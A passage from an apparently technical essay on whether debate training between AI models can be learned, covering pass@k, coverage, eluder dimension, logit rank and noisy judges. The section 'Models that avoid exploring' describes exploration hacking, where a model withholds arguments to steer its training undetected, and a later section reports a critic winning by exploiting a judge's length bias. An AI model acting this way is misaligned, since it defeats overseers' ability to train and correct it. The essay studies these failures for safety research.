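*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tests whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities, using a measure called pass@k. The experimenter samples $k$ answers to each problem and counts the problem as solved if at least one is correct. Pass@k measures how reliably a model succeeds when $k$ is small, and indicates which problems it can solve at all when $k$ is large. If reinforcement learning added new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. The study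 ran unit tests on programs and supplemented the maths scores with manual checks. It found that base models already produce correct outputs at $k=128$ or $k=1{,}024$. On this account, training mostly increases how often a model gives good answers that it already gave occasionally.

An answer with probability $p$ appears at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $k=1{,}024$, this probability is 64 percent for an answer the model writes once in 1,000 attempts and 10 percent for one it writes once in 10,000. The test is therefore informative about coverage coefficients up to about a thousand. It would usually classify the critic's refutation in the two-move debate as something the base model cannot produce.

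*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go further with a curriculum and a teacher's guidance. GRPO compares responses within a group, so if every response to a problem fails, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The proposed curriculum first samples heavily to find problems near the limit of the model's ability. A teacher then gives guidance on a small number of problems that the model never solves, until some attempts succeed and ordinary reinforcement learning can reinforce them. Models trained this way improved at pass@256 more consistently than models trained with plain reinforcement learning, and they could earn a reward on more of the training problems.

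The two findings conflict less than their titles suggest. In the curriculum, the teacher first makes improbable answers easier for the model to find, so the result does not show a model finding them by itself. In Foster and colleagues' terms, the teacher improves the reference model's coverage, and their lower bound does not rule out such outside help. Neither result rules out that plain reinforcement learning could do the same with much more sampling.

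Rare successes are harder to notice in debates than in these tests. In mathematics, a wrong answer gets no reward, so a single correct one stands out. But a critic that answers F with G still wins a fifth of the time. In groups of eight replies, 83 percent contain at least one such lucky win, so the credits are rarely all zero, but they mostly reflect luck. If the critic uses S in one reply in 10,000, only about one group in 1,250 contains it, and S accounts for roughly one in 2,200 of the critic's wins against F. S still receives positive credit on average, so enough training would strengthen it, but early progress would be very hard to see.

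A trainer could teach the critic by taking a sound argument, corrupting one step, and showing the critic where the error is. This would improve coverage for the kinds of error that people or existing models can plant, but the answerer would then have an incentive to make other kinds of error.

### Models that avoid exploring

The analysis so far treats the reference model's probabilities as fixed facts about what it can do, but a capable model might choose what to try. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, a strategic form of poor coverage in which a model changes how it explores during training to influence what training turns it into. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is a possible failure mode of reinforcement learning on sufficiently capable language models.

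In the two-move debate, a critic that withholds S against F wins 20 percent of its debates when it could win 90. Competition would normally correct a habit that loses so many debates, but only through debates in which the critic uses S. If it never does, its transcripts look exactly like those of a critic that can't find the flaw, and further self-play only produces more such transcripts. A pass@k test can't reliably distinguish the two critics either, since the model may withhold S there too.

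The coverage theorems calculate how much training is needed for a given coverage coefficient, but a model that chooses which arguments to try also determines that coefficient. The theorems therefore don't protect against a model that deliberately avoids some arguments, and a safety case for debate needs separate evidence that the models explored in good faith.

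## Does debate have the low-dimensional structure the theorems assume?

Theorems for large games also assume that experience with some positions determines the values of most others, because realizability and completeness alone do not make a large game learnable. Suppose the judge rewards only one of the $10^{30}$ plausible messages. A class with one value function for each message that might be the rewarded one satisfies both conditions, and the natural logarithm of its size is only 69, but each failed message eliminates just one function.

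### How long a learner can keep being surprised

The usual measure of this is the eluder dimension. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, describe it as the longest sequence of adversarially chosen points that a learner must observe before it can estimate the function accurately everywhere else. Let $f^*$ be the true function. A sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ counts if, for every $i$, the class contains some $f_i$ with

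$$|f_i(x_i)-f^*(x_i)|>\epsilon,\qquad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^*(x_j)\big)^2\le\epsilon^2.$$

In words, $f_i$ fits every earlier observation but is wrong about the next point. If values are linear in two features and observations are exact, this can happen at most twice, because two independent observations determine both weights. If only one message wins, it can happen about $10^{30}$ times.

The eluder dimension assumes the worst possible order of points, so it can be very pessimistic. Suppose a judge rejects arguments above some unknown length, up to 1,000 words. The eluder dimension is 1,000, because the learner might test one word, then two, then three, and so on. A learner that keeps halving the range needs only ten tests. In a debate, however, an opponent chooses many of the points, so the learner may not be able to halve the range each time.

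The multi-agent Bellman–Eluder dimension in *The Power of Exploiter* applies the same idea to games. It considers the mismatch between a value function and its own backup, averaged over distributions of positions instead of measured at single points. One such distribution is the positions that arise when two given policies play each other. A new pair of policies is a surprise if some mismatch averages close to zero under every earlier pair but not under this one. Whenever the main player's estimated value is much higher than what it can secure against the exploiter, playing the two against each other exposes a mismatch. If only a few surprises are possible, this overestimation can't continue for long. Zhan and colleagues use a variant based on evaluating given policies instead of optimising them.

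### What each kind of structure costs

The simplest structure is linear, meaning every value is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the position and the move. If every backup is also a weighted sum of those features, the Bellman–Eluder dimension is at most about $d$, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Kernel classes allow infinitely many features, so an effective dimension replaces $d$. It is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary by more than the tolerance.

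Other theorems put the structure in the transitions. Ni, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games*, assume that the probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$ after message $m$ has the form

$$P(x'\mid x,m)=\langle\phi(x,m),\,w(x')\rangle,$$

where $\phi$ and $w$ are lists of $d$ numbers that the learner has to discover. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Two-Player Mixture Markov Games*, assume instead that

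$$P(x'\mid x,m)=\langle\phi(x'\mid x,m),\,\theta\rangle,$$

with $\phi$ accessible through a known kernel and only the weights $\theta$ unknown. In the simplest case, the transition rule is a weighted mixture of known rules.

The table leaves out constants and, except in the last row, logarithms. $T$ is the number of steps, $A$ the number of joint actions and $N$ the size of the classes from which the learner picks $\phi$ and $w$. For the mixture game, the table gives the number of games that brings average exploitability down to $\epsilon$.

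| Structure | Number of games | With $T=6$, $d=100$, $\epsilon=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Values linear in known features | $T^2d^2/\epsilon^2$ | 36 million |
| Transitions a mixture of known rules | $T^3d^2/\epsilon^2$ | 216 million |
| Low-rank transitions, features unknown | $T^6d^4A^2\log N/\epsilon^2$ | $5\times10^{14}\times A^2\log N$ |

The first two numbers are large but conceivable. The third is hopeless for whole messages, because $A=10^{30}$ makes it more than $10^{74}$.

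### Transcripts never have low-rank transitions

The low-rank assumption also fails if the states are full transcripts. The transition probabilities then form a matrix with a row for each pair of transcript and message and a column for each next transcript. Message $m$ after transcript $x$ always leads to $xm$, so each row contains a single 1. No other pair leads to $xm$, so each column also contains a single 1. The matrix is therefore a permutation matrix, which has full rank.

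In the two-move debate, the critic's turn can produce four transcripts, HG, HS, FG and FS (the honest or flawed argument followed by the general or specific rebuttal), so the rank is 4. With $10^{30}$ plausible arguments and $10^{30}$ plausible replies to each, the rank is $10^{60}$.

Using an approximate model doesn't lower the rank if the model gives the correct next transcript more than half the probability in every row. After reordering, each diagonal entry is then larger than the sum of the other entries in its row, and a square matrix with that property always has full rank.

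The assumption that transitions have rank $d$ fails because it requires predicting more than who will win, which is all a debater needs to predict. Under this assumption, the expected value of *any* function of the next transcript is linear in $\phi(x,m)$. This makes completeness automatic, but it means that $d$ numbers must be enough to predict every detail of the next transcript, including its third word.

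The mixture model has the opposite problem. The transitions of a debate satisfy it with $d=1$, since the only rule is to append the message and everyone knows it. But Li and colleagues treat the rewards as known, and in a debate the judge's verdicts are the one thing the learner has to find out. One can bring the judge back in by treating the verdict as a final random move to a state called "win" or "loss". The assumption then becomes

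$$p(x)=\langle\phi(x),\theta\rangle,$$

which says that the probability of winning is a weighted sum of known features of the finished transcript.

### A judge who reacts to only a few properties

Suppose the judge's decision depends only on ten yes-or-no properties of the transcript. Transcripts then fall into at most 1,024 groups. If the group after the next message depends only on the current group and that message, a learner could replace the transcript with its group and play a much smaller game.

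Both *The Power of Exploiter* and Ni and colleagues cover games in which the learner has to discover such groups, but they require all positions in a group to have the same distribution of next positions. Full transcripts violate this requirement because each one contains all the earlier text, so different transcripts lead to different next transcripts. To meet the requirement, the trainer would have to discard the old text, which requires knowing what the judge ignores. The algorithms also sometimes choose actions uniformly at random, which in a debate would be random strings.

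Learning would be much easier if the judge added up the merits of each message, but such a judge couldn't recognise a refutation. If the answerer's chance of winning is $a(m)+b(c)$ for argument $m$ and reply $c$, the critic's best reply is the one with the smallest $b$, whatever the argument. Backing up values to the previous turn then only adds a constant, so linear values stay linear at every turn. In the two-move debate, however, switching from the general rebuttal to the specific one lowers the answerer's chance of winning by 0.05 after an honest argument and by 0.70 after a flawed one. An additive judge would have to make the two drops equal.

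The features must therefore describe how well the reply fits the argument. In the earlier example, a flaw can be in any of $k$ places and each flaw has its own refutation. The table of win rates has 0.10 on the diagonal, where the reply identifies the argument's flaw, and 0.80 everywhere else, and its rank is $k$. A learner that already has the feature "this reply identifies this argument's flaw" needs only two weights, 0.80 for the constant term and −0.70 for the feature.

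The dimension of a debate thus depends on what the learner starts with. In the extreme case, every judge is linear in a single feature, $p(x)$ itself. Saying that low-dimensional features exist is therefore informative only if one can also say how the learner gets them.

A pretrained model could plausibly supply low-dimensional structure. A trainer could freeze the network and train only a linear layer on its last hidden state. If that state has 4,096 numbers, the dimension is at most about 4,096, and the first formula in the table gives 60 billion games. But realizability and completeness then become much stronger assumptions, because weighted sums of the same frozen numbers must express both who would win under best play and the result of every backup. Training more of the network relaxes those assumptions, but the bound on dimension no longer applies.

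### One neuron is enough to hide a winning message

The bound doesn't carry over to neural networks in general. Li, Foster and colleagues prove that with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the eluder dimension can be exponentially larger than the number of features.

For example, a single neuron with only 1,000 parameters can represent a judge who rewards any one of $10^{60}$ arguments and ignores the rest. Suppose the neuron outputs $\max(0,\langle w,x\rangle-\tfrac12)$, where $w$ and $x$ are unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The unit sphere has room for more than $10^{60}$ points such that the inner product of any two is at most ½. If $w$ is one of these points, the neuron outputs ½ there and zero at all the others.

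A judge is easier to learn if its verdict probability increases smoothly with a weighted sum of features. If the slope also stays above some positive number, the eluder dimension is again small. The logistic curve meets this condition for moderate scores, but it flattens as the judge becomes more certain, which makes the bound worse.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* also shows that some classes have a small eluder dimension even though no small set of features represents them through any monotone activation. Debate could therefore be learnable even if it is not linear in any small set of features.

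*Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) studies how many mistakes a learner makes when it classifies inputs one at a time and the correct labels come from a network with a known margin. The margin is the distance between the inputs and the boundaries drawn by the network's first layer. The number of mistakes can grow exponentially with the input dimension if the margin is small, and linearly even if the margin is constant. Bounds that don't depend on the dimension need further assumptions about the network and the inputs.

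These worst-case results cover every setting of the weights, but fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model and may stay in a region where the network behaves much more simply. An extension of the mixture-game theorem handles this case by treating the neural network as a kernel model plus an approximation error. Experiments would need to test whether a language model trained on debates stays in such a region.

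### The low rank of language models' predictions

The most direct evidence of low-dimensional structure comes from Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They build a matrix from a model's logits, the scores it turns into next-token probabilities. Each row is a history $h$, the beginning of a text. Each column is a future $f$, a possible continuation, together with a next token $z$. The entry is the model's log-probability for $z$ after $h$ followed by $f$, minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary $\Sigma$:

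$$L(z\mid hf)=\log P(z\mid hf)-\frac{1}{|\Sigma|}\sum_{z'}\log P(z'\mid hf).$$

If this matrix has rank $d$, then $d$ numbers summarise everything in the history that matters for what the model writes next.

The experiments covered OLMo-1b and 7b, Llama-1b, Gemma-1b and Mamba-1.4b, which isn't a transformer. The main experiments used about 10,000 histories and about 10,000 futures from fragments of Wikipedia text. The full matrix would have had some $10^{13}$ entries, so the researchers kept only the 50 most likely next tokens for each future. They also tested OLMo-1b on scientific papers, code, mathematics and web text.

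The $i$-th largest singular value, which measures how much the $i$-th direction contributes to the matrix, fell roughly as $i^{-\alpha}$. For most matrices $\alpha$ was slightly above ½, and for OLMo-7b it was about 0.536. If $\alpha$ is above ½, the rank needed for a given relative error stays bounded as the matrix grows, but below ½ it grows in proportion to the size of the matrix. An untrained OLMo-1b had $\alpha\approx0.374$, so the structure comes from training, and it appears early in pretraining.

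Because $\alpha=0.536$ is only just above the critical value, a good approximation still needs a very high rank. The relative error of a rank-$r$ approximation to an unlimited matrix falls as $r^{-0.036}$, so halving the error requires multiplying the rank by about 230 million.

The low rank does have a surprising practical consequence. Golowich and colleagues generated a continuation of a target prompt by combining the model's predictions for other texts:

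1. They found weights $v_h$ such that the target's row of the matrix is approximately the weighted sum of the rows of the other histories.
2. For each new token, they appended the text generated so far to every one of those histories and asked the model for its next-token logits.
3. They added up these logits with the weights $v_h$, sampled a token from the result and repeated.

With OLMo-1b and 15-token continuations, this method came closer to the model's own predictions than a late pretraining checkpoint or the same model limited to five tokens of context. It still beat those baselines when the other histories were random tokens, although the match was worse. Finding the weights required querying the model on the target prompt, so the method doesn't reconstruct the prompt's effect from the other histories alone.

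An exactly low-rank model is also equivalent to a simple machine that keeps a state of $d$ numbers. At each step, the machine multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the latest token and the position, then computes the next token's logits from the new state. This state is the kind of compact summary of a transcript that the group-based theorems require.

The same researchers prove in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) that an algorithm can learn to imitate an approximately low-rank model in polynomial time if it can query the model's logits after any text. The algorithm keeps a list of test futures, checks its predictions on fresh samples, and adds a future to the list whenever a prediction fails. Each failure reveals a new direction among $d$, so the eluder argument again limits the failures at each position to about $d$, up to logarithmic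 factors. Samples alone wouldn't be enough, because even models of rank 2 can encode a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable to learn from samples.

The theorem assumes that the approximation error falls as a high power of the rank $d$. In an experiment with OLMo2-1b, the average error fell only as $d^{-0.1}$, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, produced readable but clumsy text at rank 4,000.

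### From the debaters' text to the judge's verdict

Low logit rank is a property of one model's logits, but the game theorems need structure in the payoffs and in the values under every policy that training might produce. Low logit rank doesn't guarantee that structure. For example, a debater that picks tokens uniformly at random has logit rank zero, because all its logits are equal, but the judge may still reward only one string in $10^{30}$.

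The results are more relevant if the judge is also a language model. Its verdict is then a next-token prediction. Let the histories be arguments and the futures be replies followed by a request for a verdict. If the judge puts all its probability on two verdict tokens, the difference between their logits is the log-odds that the answerer wins. A judge with logit rank $d$ therefore satisfies

$$\log\frac{p(mc)}{1-p(mc)}=\langle\phi(m),\psi(c)\rangle$$

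for some $d$-dimensional $\phi$ and $\psi$. This is a statement about payoffs, and unlike the additive judge it allows refutations, because the effect of a reply can depend on the argument.

The published measurements provide little evidence about whether the approximation is accurate where accuracy matters in a debate. Both papers average the error over histories and futures that are mostly unrelated, whereas a refutation is a reply that fits one particular argument. For example, replacing every entry of the table with $k=1{,}000$ flaws and refutations by 0.80 gives a rank-one matrix with an average error of only 0.0007. But the errors are all on the diagonal, where each is 0.70, so the approximation erases every refutation.

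*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* argues that average error describes language models more accurately than the worst-case error used in the exploiter theorem. That is probably right, but a critic in a debate looks for the worst case, so average error may not be the right measure there.

There is some evidence that the low-dimensional structure extends beyond ordinary text. Golowich and colleagues found that linear relationships between histories largely survived when they scrambled the tokens of the futures, and that different trained models shared many of these relationships. Neither test involved text that someone had optimised to be misjudged. A useful experiment would use a model as judge, fill a matrix with flawed arguments and their matching refutations, and measure how the error on the matched pairs falls as the rank of the approximation increases.

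Even if the judge were exactly low-rank, the search problem would remain. The value of an argument is the minimum of $\langle\phi(m),\psi(c)\rangle$ over all replies, converted to a probability, and a minimum of linear functions is generally not linear in $\phi(m)$. The verdicts could therefore have ten dimensions while the values one step earlier, before the reply, are far more complex.

### Fine-tuning with very few parameters

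Other evidence comes from how few parameters reinforcement learning needs to train. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model's original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that it adds to them. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even at minimal rank, which still means about 3 million parameters for Llama3-8B. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) describes a method that reaches 90 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with fewer than 100 trained parameters. Supervised fine-tuning with so few parameters barely improved on the base model.

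The review mentions an information-theoretic explanation, which is that reinforcement learning needs little capacity. This also makes sense for debate, since a win-or-lose verdict carries at most one bit. Fewer than 100 parameters of 16 bits each allow at most $2^{1600}$ policies, so $\log N$ in the sample bounds would be at most about 1,100, which is small.

But a small number of parameters doesn't imply a small eluder dimension. In the class with one winning message in $10^{30}$, 100 bits are enough to specify any member, yet the class is as hard to learn as any other of that size. These results also describe a single model improving against a fixed reward. In self-play, the reward for an argument changes with the opponent, and each new best response might need a different small set of parameters.

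*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a less encouraging explanation for low-rank updates. Most reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it strengthens existing signals and introduces few new directions. If this is right, the updates may look simple partly because the model explores poorly. A critic that never tries the specific refutation would fail to learn the game, and its training would appear to have fewer dimensions than the game does.

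## Can debaters learn the judge from its verdicts?

The theorems for large games assume indirectly that the judge is predictable, through conditions on value functions and features. Lechner and colleagues make the assumption about the judge directly. Their debaters start with a list of possible judges that includes the real one, and use the verdicts to work out what the real judge accepts. The theory needs no value functions, coverage or features. Unlike some other models of debate, it also gives the debaters no oracle for the payoffs, so they have to learn the judge.

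They make learning central because even a superhuman system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, it has probably learned something about the cases that nature produces. On this view, AI systems will be ahead of their human judges mainly in what they have learned.

### Judges as verifiers

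A verifier is a function $v$ that takes a question and a finished debate and returns a label, 0 or 1. In the shortest debates, the answerer states a label $\hat y$ for question $x$ and gives an argument $p$, the critic gives a reply $r$, and the verdict is $v(x,p,r)$. The answerer wins if the verdict equals $\hat y$. A verifier is valid if, for every question, exactly one label $y$ satisfies

$$\exists p\;\forall r:\quad v(x,p,r)=y.$$

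In words, some argument for $y$ wins against every reply, and no argument for the other label does. The correct answer is then $y$, written $h_v(x)$. Longer debates add more alternating turns to the formula.

A verifier class $\mathcal V$ is the set of valid verifiers that the debaters consider possible. In the realizable case, a single verifier $v^*$ in the class gives every verdict, and the correct answer to question $x$ is $h^*(x)=h_{v^*}(x)$. A mistake is a round in which the answerer's label differs from $h^*(x)$. The environment chooses the questions, and the theory counts mistakes over $T$ rounds. If the debaters knew $v^*$ and both played optimally, the answerer would make no mistakes.

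The two-move debate fits this definition if we round each probability to a win or a loss. The honest argument (H) then beats both replies, while the flawed one (F) beats the general rebuttal (G) and loses to the specific one (S).

In this theory, the judge's verdicts determine which label is correct. If a debater can defend a false label against every reply by sounding confident, that label is $h^*(x)$, and the theory counts no mistakes against debaters who learn to give it. Debaters who learn the judge therefore also learn its biases. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to play both roles before one frozen judge. Without a word limit, the critic's replies grew much longer, and it soon won on almost every question because the judge favoured length.

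### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

The debaters see each verdict but never $h^*(x)$. The two can differ because an answerer can win with a false label if the critic replies badly, so the debaters don't know how many mistakes they have made.

Ordinary online learning is easier in this respect because the learner sees the correct label after each prediction. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) describes the classical result, which Nick Littlestone proved in 1988. The result uses a binary tree with a question at each node and an edge for each label. If every branch agrees with some function in the class, an adversary can walk down the tree and declare every prediction wrong. The Littlestone dimension $L$ is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind, and it equals the smallest number of mistakes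 that a deterministic learner can guarantee.

A debate tree needs more edges because the feedback depends on what the debaters say. Each node contains the next question and the verdict on the previous debate, and has one outgoing edge for each combination of a label and a complete debate. Every path must be consistent with at least one verifier in the class. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) uses a similar tree for a learner that justifies its predictions by pointing to earlier examples.

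For a path $q$ through the tree $\mathcal T$, let $\mathcal H_q$ be the set of answer functions that still fit the verdicts. Let $m(h,q)$ be the number of mistakes the debaters have made if $h$ is the correct one. The depth of the tree is

$$\operatorname{depth}(\mathcal T)=\min_{q}\,\max_{h\in\mathcal H_q} m(h,q).$$

We take the minimum because the debaters choose their own labels and arguments, and the maximum because they don't know which $h$ is correct. If two functions still fit, one implying three mistakes and the other seven, the debaters may already have made seven. The debate learning dimension of $\mathcal V$ is the largest depth of any debate tree for $\mathcal V$.

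Lechner and colleagues prove that this dimension equals the smallest number of mistakes that deterministic, cooperating debaters can guarantee. The environment can force that many by following the deepest tree. The debaters can avoid making more by choosing, in each round, the label and debate that minimise the largest total of past and future mistakes the environment could still force. Nobody could run this strategy on real debates, because with $10^{30}$ messages available to each side, a single node has $2\times10^{60}$ edges.

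A class from one of the proofs shows where the mistakes come from. It has one question and 41 possible judges. One judge always returns 0. Each of the others is matched to a different one of 40 arguments and returns 1 only if either debater uses that argument. The correct label is therefore 0 for the first judge and 1 for the rest.

Cooperating debaters can test two arguments per debate, so they need 20 debates to test all 40. If they alternate between the two labels while they search, they make at most 10 mistakes. No deterministic strategy can guarantee fewer, because if the first 19 verdicts are all 0, two arguments remain untested and both labels are still possible. At least 10 of the debaters' 19 guesses are then wrong under one of the two labels. The dimension is therefore 10. If someone had revealed the correct label after the first debate, the debaters would have made at most one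 mistake.

In general, this construction uses $4d+1$ judges to reach dimension $d$, so mistakes grow in proportion to the number of candidate judges, whereas in ordinary online learning they grow only with the logarithm of that number. With $10^{30}$ possible favourite arguments, the dimension would be $2.5\times10^{29}$. Knowing that the judge is on the list therefore helps only if the list is short or if debaters can learn something about other arguments from a verdict on one, which is the kind of structure the eluder dimension measures.

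The dimension can also make learning look much harder than it is, because it covers only deterministic debaters. In another example from the same work, every question has the same correct label $b$, and the debaters have two possible arguments and two possible replies. For each question, one of the four combinations produces the wrong verdict. If the debaters choose their messages at random, each verdict equals $b$ with probability ¾. By following the majority of past verdicts, they make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long the debates continue.

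If the debaters are deterministic, the environment can ask a new question each time and make the exceptional combination the one they are about to choose. The verdicts then carry no information, so the debate learning dimension is infinite. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, randomising can at most halve the number of mistakes. Language models normally sample their words, so an infinite debate learning dimension would not show that they can't learn the judge.

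### A critic with nothing to lose

The theorem about the dimension assumes the debaters cooperate, but debate training makes them opponents. A common way to analyse opponents is to have each minimise its worst-case loss, the number of debates it could lose against the most damaging opponent. Lechner and colleagues show that this goal is too weak when the judge is unknown.

Their example has one question, two labels, two arguments and two replies. Each of the four possible judges has a correct label $b$ and a winning argument $c$:

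| | Critic replies 0 | Critic replies 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer uses argument $c$ | $b$ | $b$ |
| Answerer uses the other argument | 0 | 1 |

The winning argument secures $b$ whatever the critic replies. After the other argument, the verdict is whichever label the critic names.

The answerer can choose among four combinations of label and argument. It tries them in random order, moving to the next only after a loss. It then loses at most 1.5 debates on average, because an average of 1.5 wrong combinations come before the right one. No strategy has a lower average number of losses in the worst case.

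In the worst case, the critic loses all $T$ debates whatever it does, because the answerer might use the winning argument every time. Every critic is therefore worst-case optimal, including one that always names the same label as the answerer. If the answerer starts with the wrong label and the other argument, it wins every debate against this critic and never tries anything else. This happens with probability ¼, so the expected number of mistakes is at least $T/4$.

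The answerer can also reach the same combination after first losing with the wrong label and the winning argument. Counting these cases raises the expected number of mistakes to about $T/3$. In 1,000 debates, the answerer makes about 333 mistakes but loses 0.25 debates on average, so a trainer watching its win rate would not notice the mistakes.

To repair the objective, Lechner and colleagues replace the critic's loss with regret, measured here against the rounds it could have won. Let $L_A$ and $L_C$ be the numbers of debates that the answerer and the critic lose. Let $U$ be the number of rounds in which the answerer gives the correct label and argues for it in a way that no reply can defeat. The critic's regret is $L_C-U$, and the answerer's regret is simply $L_A$. The number of mistakes $M$ then satisfies

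$$M\le L_A+(L_C-U).$$

This holds because exactly one side loses each debate, so $L_A+L_C=T$, and because none of the $U$ rounds contains a mistake.

A critic that always names the opposite label has zero regret. Every combination except the correct one loses against this critic, so the answerer loses 1.5 debates on average before finding the correct one. This bounds the expected number of mistakes at 1.5. The exact average is 1, because one of the three losing combinations has the correct label and so doesn't count as a mistake.

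The agreeing critic behaves like the critic that plays G against F in the two-move debate. The example doesn't show that rewarding a critic for winning would produce an agreeing critic. Naming the opposite label wins more debates, and ordinary reinforcement learning would strengthen that reply once the critic tried it. Subtracting $U$ doesn't change which reply is better in a given round, and GRPO already gives no credit in rounds where every reply loses. The result is a reason to be cautious about guarantees that bound only worst-case losses.

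### Opposed and cooperating debaters

Minimising regret doesn't always lead to learning either. In a second example, one question $e$ has an unknown correct label $b$, and the judge returns $b$ whatever the debaters say. On every other question, the correct label is 0. The answerer has two arguments, one that guarantees a verdict of 0 and one that lets the critic obtain a verdict of 1. Which argument is safe varies arbitrarily from question to question.

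Cooperating debaters always answer 0 on the other questions and learn $b$ from the first verdict on $e$, so they make at most one mistake. An opposed answerer facing a stream of new questions must guess which argument is safe, and a determined critic beats it half the time, so its worst-case regret is at least $T/2$. An answerer that also guesses randomly every time it is asked $e$ has the same worst-case regret, so it counts as optimal by that measure. If the environment asks only $e$, this answerer makes $T/2$ mistakes on average.

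Lechner and colleagues describe the example as one where opposed debaters cannot learn, which is stronger than what their proof shows. An answerer that stores the last verdict on $e$ has the same worst-case regret and makes at most one mistake, even against a fully opposed critic. The critic cannot influence the verdict on $e$, so its opposition doesn't cause the failure. Once some questions make a regret of $T/2$ unavoidable, an answerer can minimise worst-case regret without doing well on the others.

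Opposition between the debaters does slow learning with the 41 judges. If the answerer defends label 1, it tries new arguments, while the critic does best to repeat one that has already failed. If the answerer defends 0, the critic tries new arguments and the answerer repeats a failed one. After the first debate, they test one new argument per debate instead of two, so the search takes about 40 debates instead of 20.

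However, cooperation is hard to reward. The number of mistakes depends on labels that nobody observes, so a trainer can't base the debaters' rewards on it. The theory assumes that both debaters already aim for the correct answer, which is what debate training is supposed to achieve. If the trainer instead rewarded both debaters whenever the answerer won, the critic would do best by agreeing with the answerer.

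The closest format that researchers have tested lets the critic decide whether to agree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that such a critic helped weaker judges in three of five pairings of models, but they didn't train the debaters. Their related post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describes a scheme that gives positive and negative rewards when the debaters disagree, gives nothing when they agree on a correct answer, and penalises both when they agree on a wrong one. A commenter objected that the format amounts to a grader with extra scaffolding and that oversight research needs to test adversarial debaters. This objection is serious because, where nobody has the correct labels, the penalty works only if the judge catches an error that neither debater has mentioned.

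### When some verdicts are wrong

Suppose that up to $k$ verdicts differ from those of $v^*$. In ordinary online learning with $k$ wrong labels, the best randomised learner makes

$$k+O\!\left(\sqrt{kL}+L\right)$$

mistakes, and Filmus and colleagues show that this is optimal up to constants. With $k=100$ and $L=10$, it is about 140 if we ignore the constants. Over a long run, the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels.

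Wrong verdicts do much more damage in debate. For every dimension $d$, Lechner and colleagues construct a class in which every learner makes on the order of $kd$ mistakes, even if the debaters cooperate and choose at random. With $k=100$ and $d=10$, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes.

This example uses the class with 41 judges. The environment can change up to 100 verdicts from 1 to 0, and it does so when the debaters use the judge's favourite argument. They therefore have to use that argument 101 times to see a 1. Since they don't know which argument it is, they have to repeat all the others too. The proof gives at least $kd-\tfrac14$ expected mistakes over $4kd$ debates. Here, at most 2.5 percent of the 4,000 verdicts are wrong, but the debaters get about 25 percent of the answers wrong.

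A randomised strategy shows that the damage never exceeds this order of magnitude:

1. The debaters run $4k$ copies of the optimal learner for reliable verdicts and give the label that most copies favour.
2. They pick one copy at random, use its arguments and show the verdict only to that copy.

A wrong verdict then affects only one copy, so at least $3k$ copies remain reliable. If the majority label is wrong, at least $2k$ copies favoured it, including at least $k$ reliable ones. The randomly chosen copy is one of these reliable copies with probability at least ¼. Each reliable copy makes at most $d$ mistakes when chosen, so the expected total is at most $16kd$.

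The lower bound depends on errors occurring at the worst possible moments. Suppose instead that each verdict in the 41-judge example is wrong independently with probability 2.5 percent. The debaters can test each of the 20 pairs of arguments five times and take the majority verdict for each pair. This takes 100 debates and involves 50 mistakes, after which the debaters know the correct label with probability at least 99.7 percent.

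Errors at random times also hurt. In the example where random arguments reveal $b$ three-quarters of the time, suppose that a random third of the rounds always return the wrong label. Each verdict then equals $b$ with probability $\tfrac23\times\tfrac34=\tfrac12$, so the debaters learn nothing and make mistakes half the time. An ordinary online learner with a third of its labels wrong would approach an error rate of one third. The debaters' error rate is higher by a factor of 1.5, which is far smaller than $d$.

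Bar Oz and colleagues found similar fragility in their protocol, even though the learner receives the correct label after each mistake, so hidden labels are not the only source of the problem. They also found that for some classes the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong feedback, so the damage wrong feedback does depends on the class.

Real judges give inconsistent verdicts much more often than in these examples. In the two-move debate, an honest answerer loses 35 percent of its debates against S. If we count those losses as wrong verdicts, $k$ is $0.35T$, and the upper bound of $16kd$ exceeds the number of debates. Repeated judging can reduce this noise. Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times per debate and used the average as the reward. If each vote favours the honest answerer with probability 0.65, a majority vote of eight is still wrong or tied 29 percent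 of the time, and reducing that to 1 percent takes about 55 votes.

Collecting more votes doesn't correct a consistent bias. The theory treats a biased judge as a different verifier, so its errors count as correct answers.

### Starting with a model of the judge

Language models already know a good deal about what persuades people and other models. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had language models argue legal disputes before language-model judges, and stronger advocates typically won 58 to 71 percent of the time. This suggests that some persuasive skills work on many judges, although an advocate can also win by making a better argument, without knowing anything about the judge.

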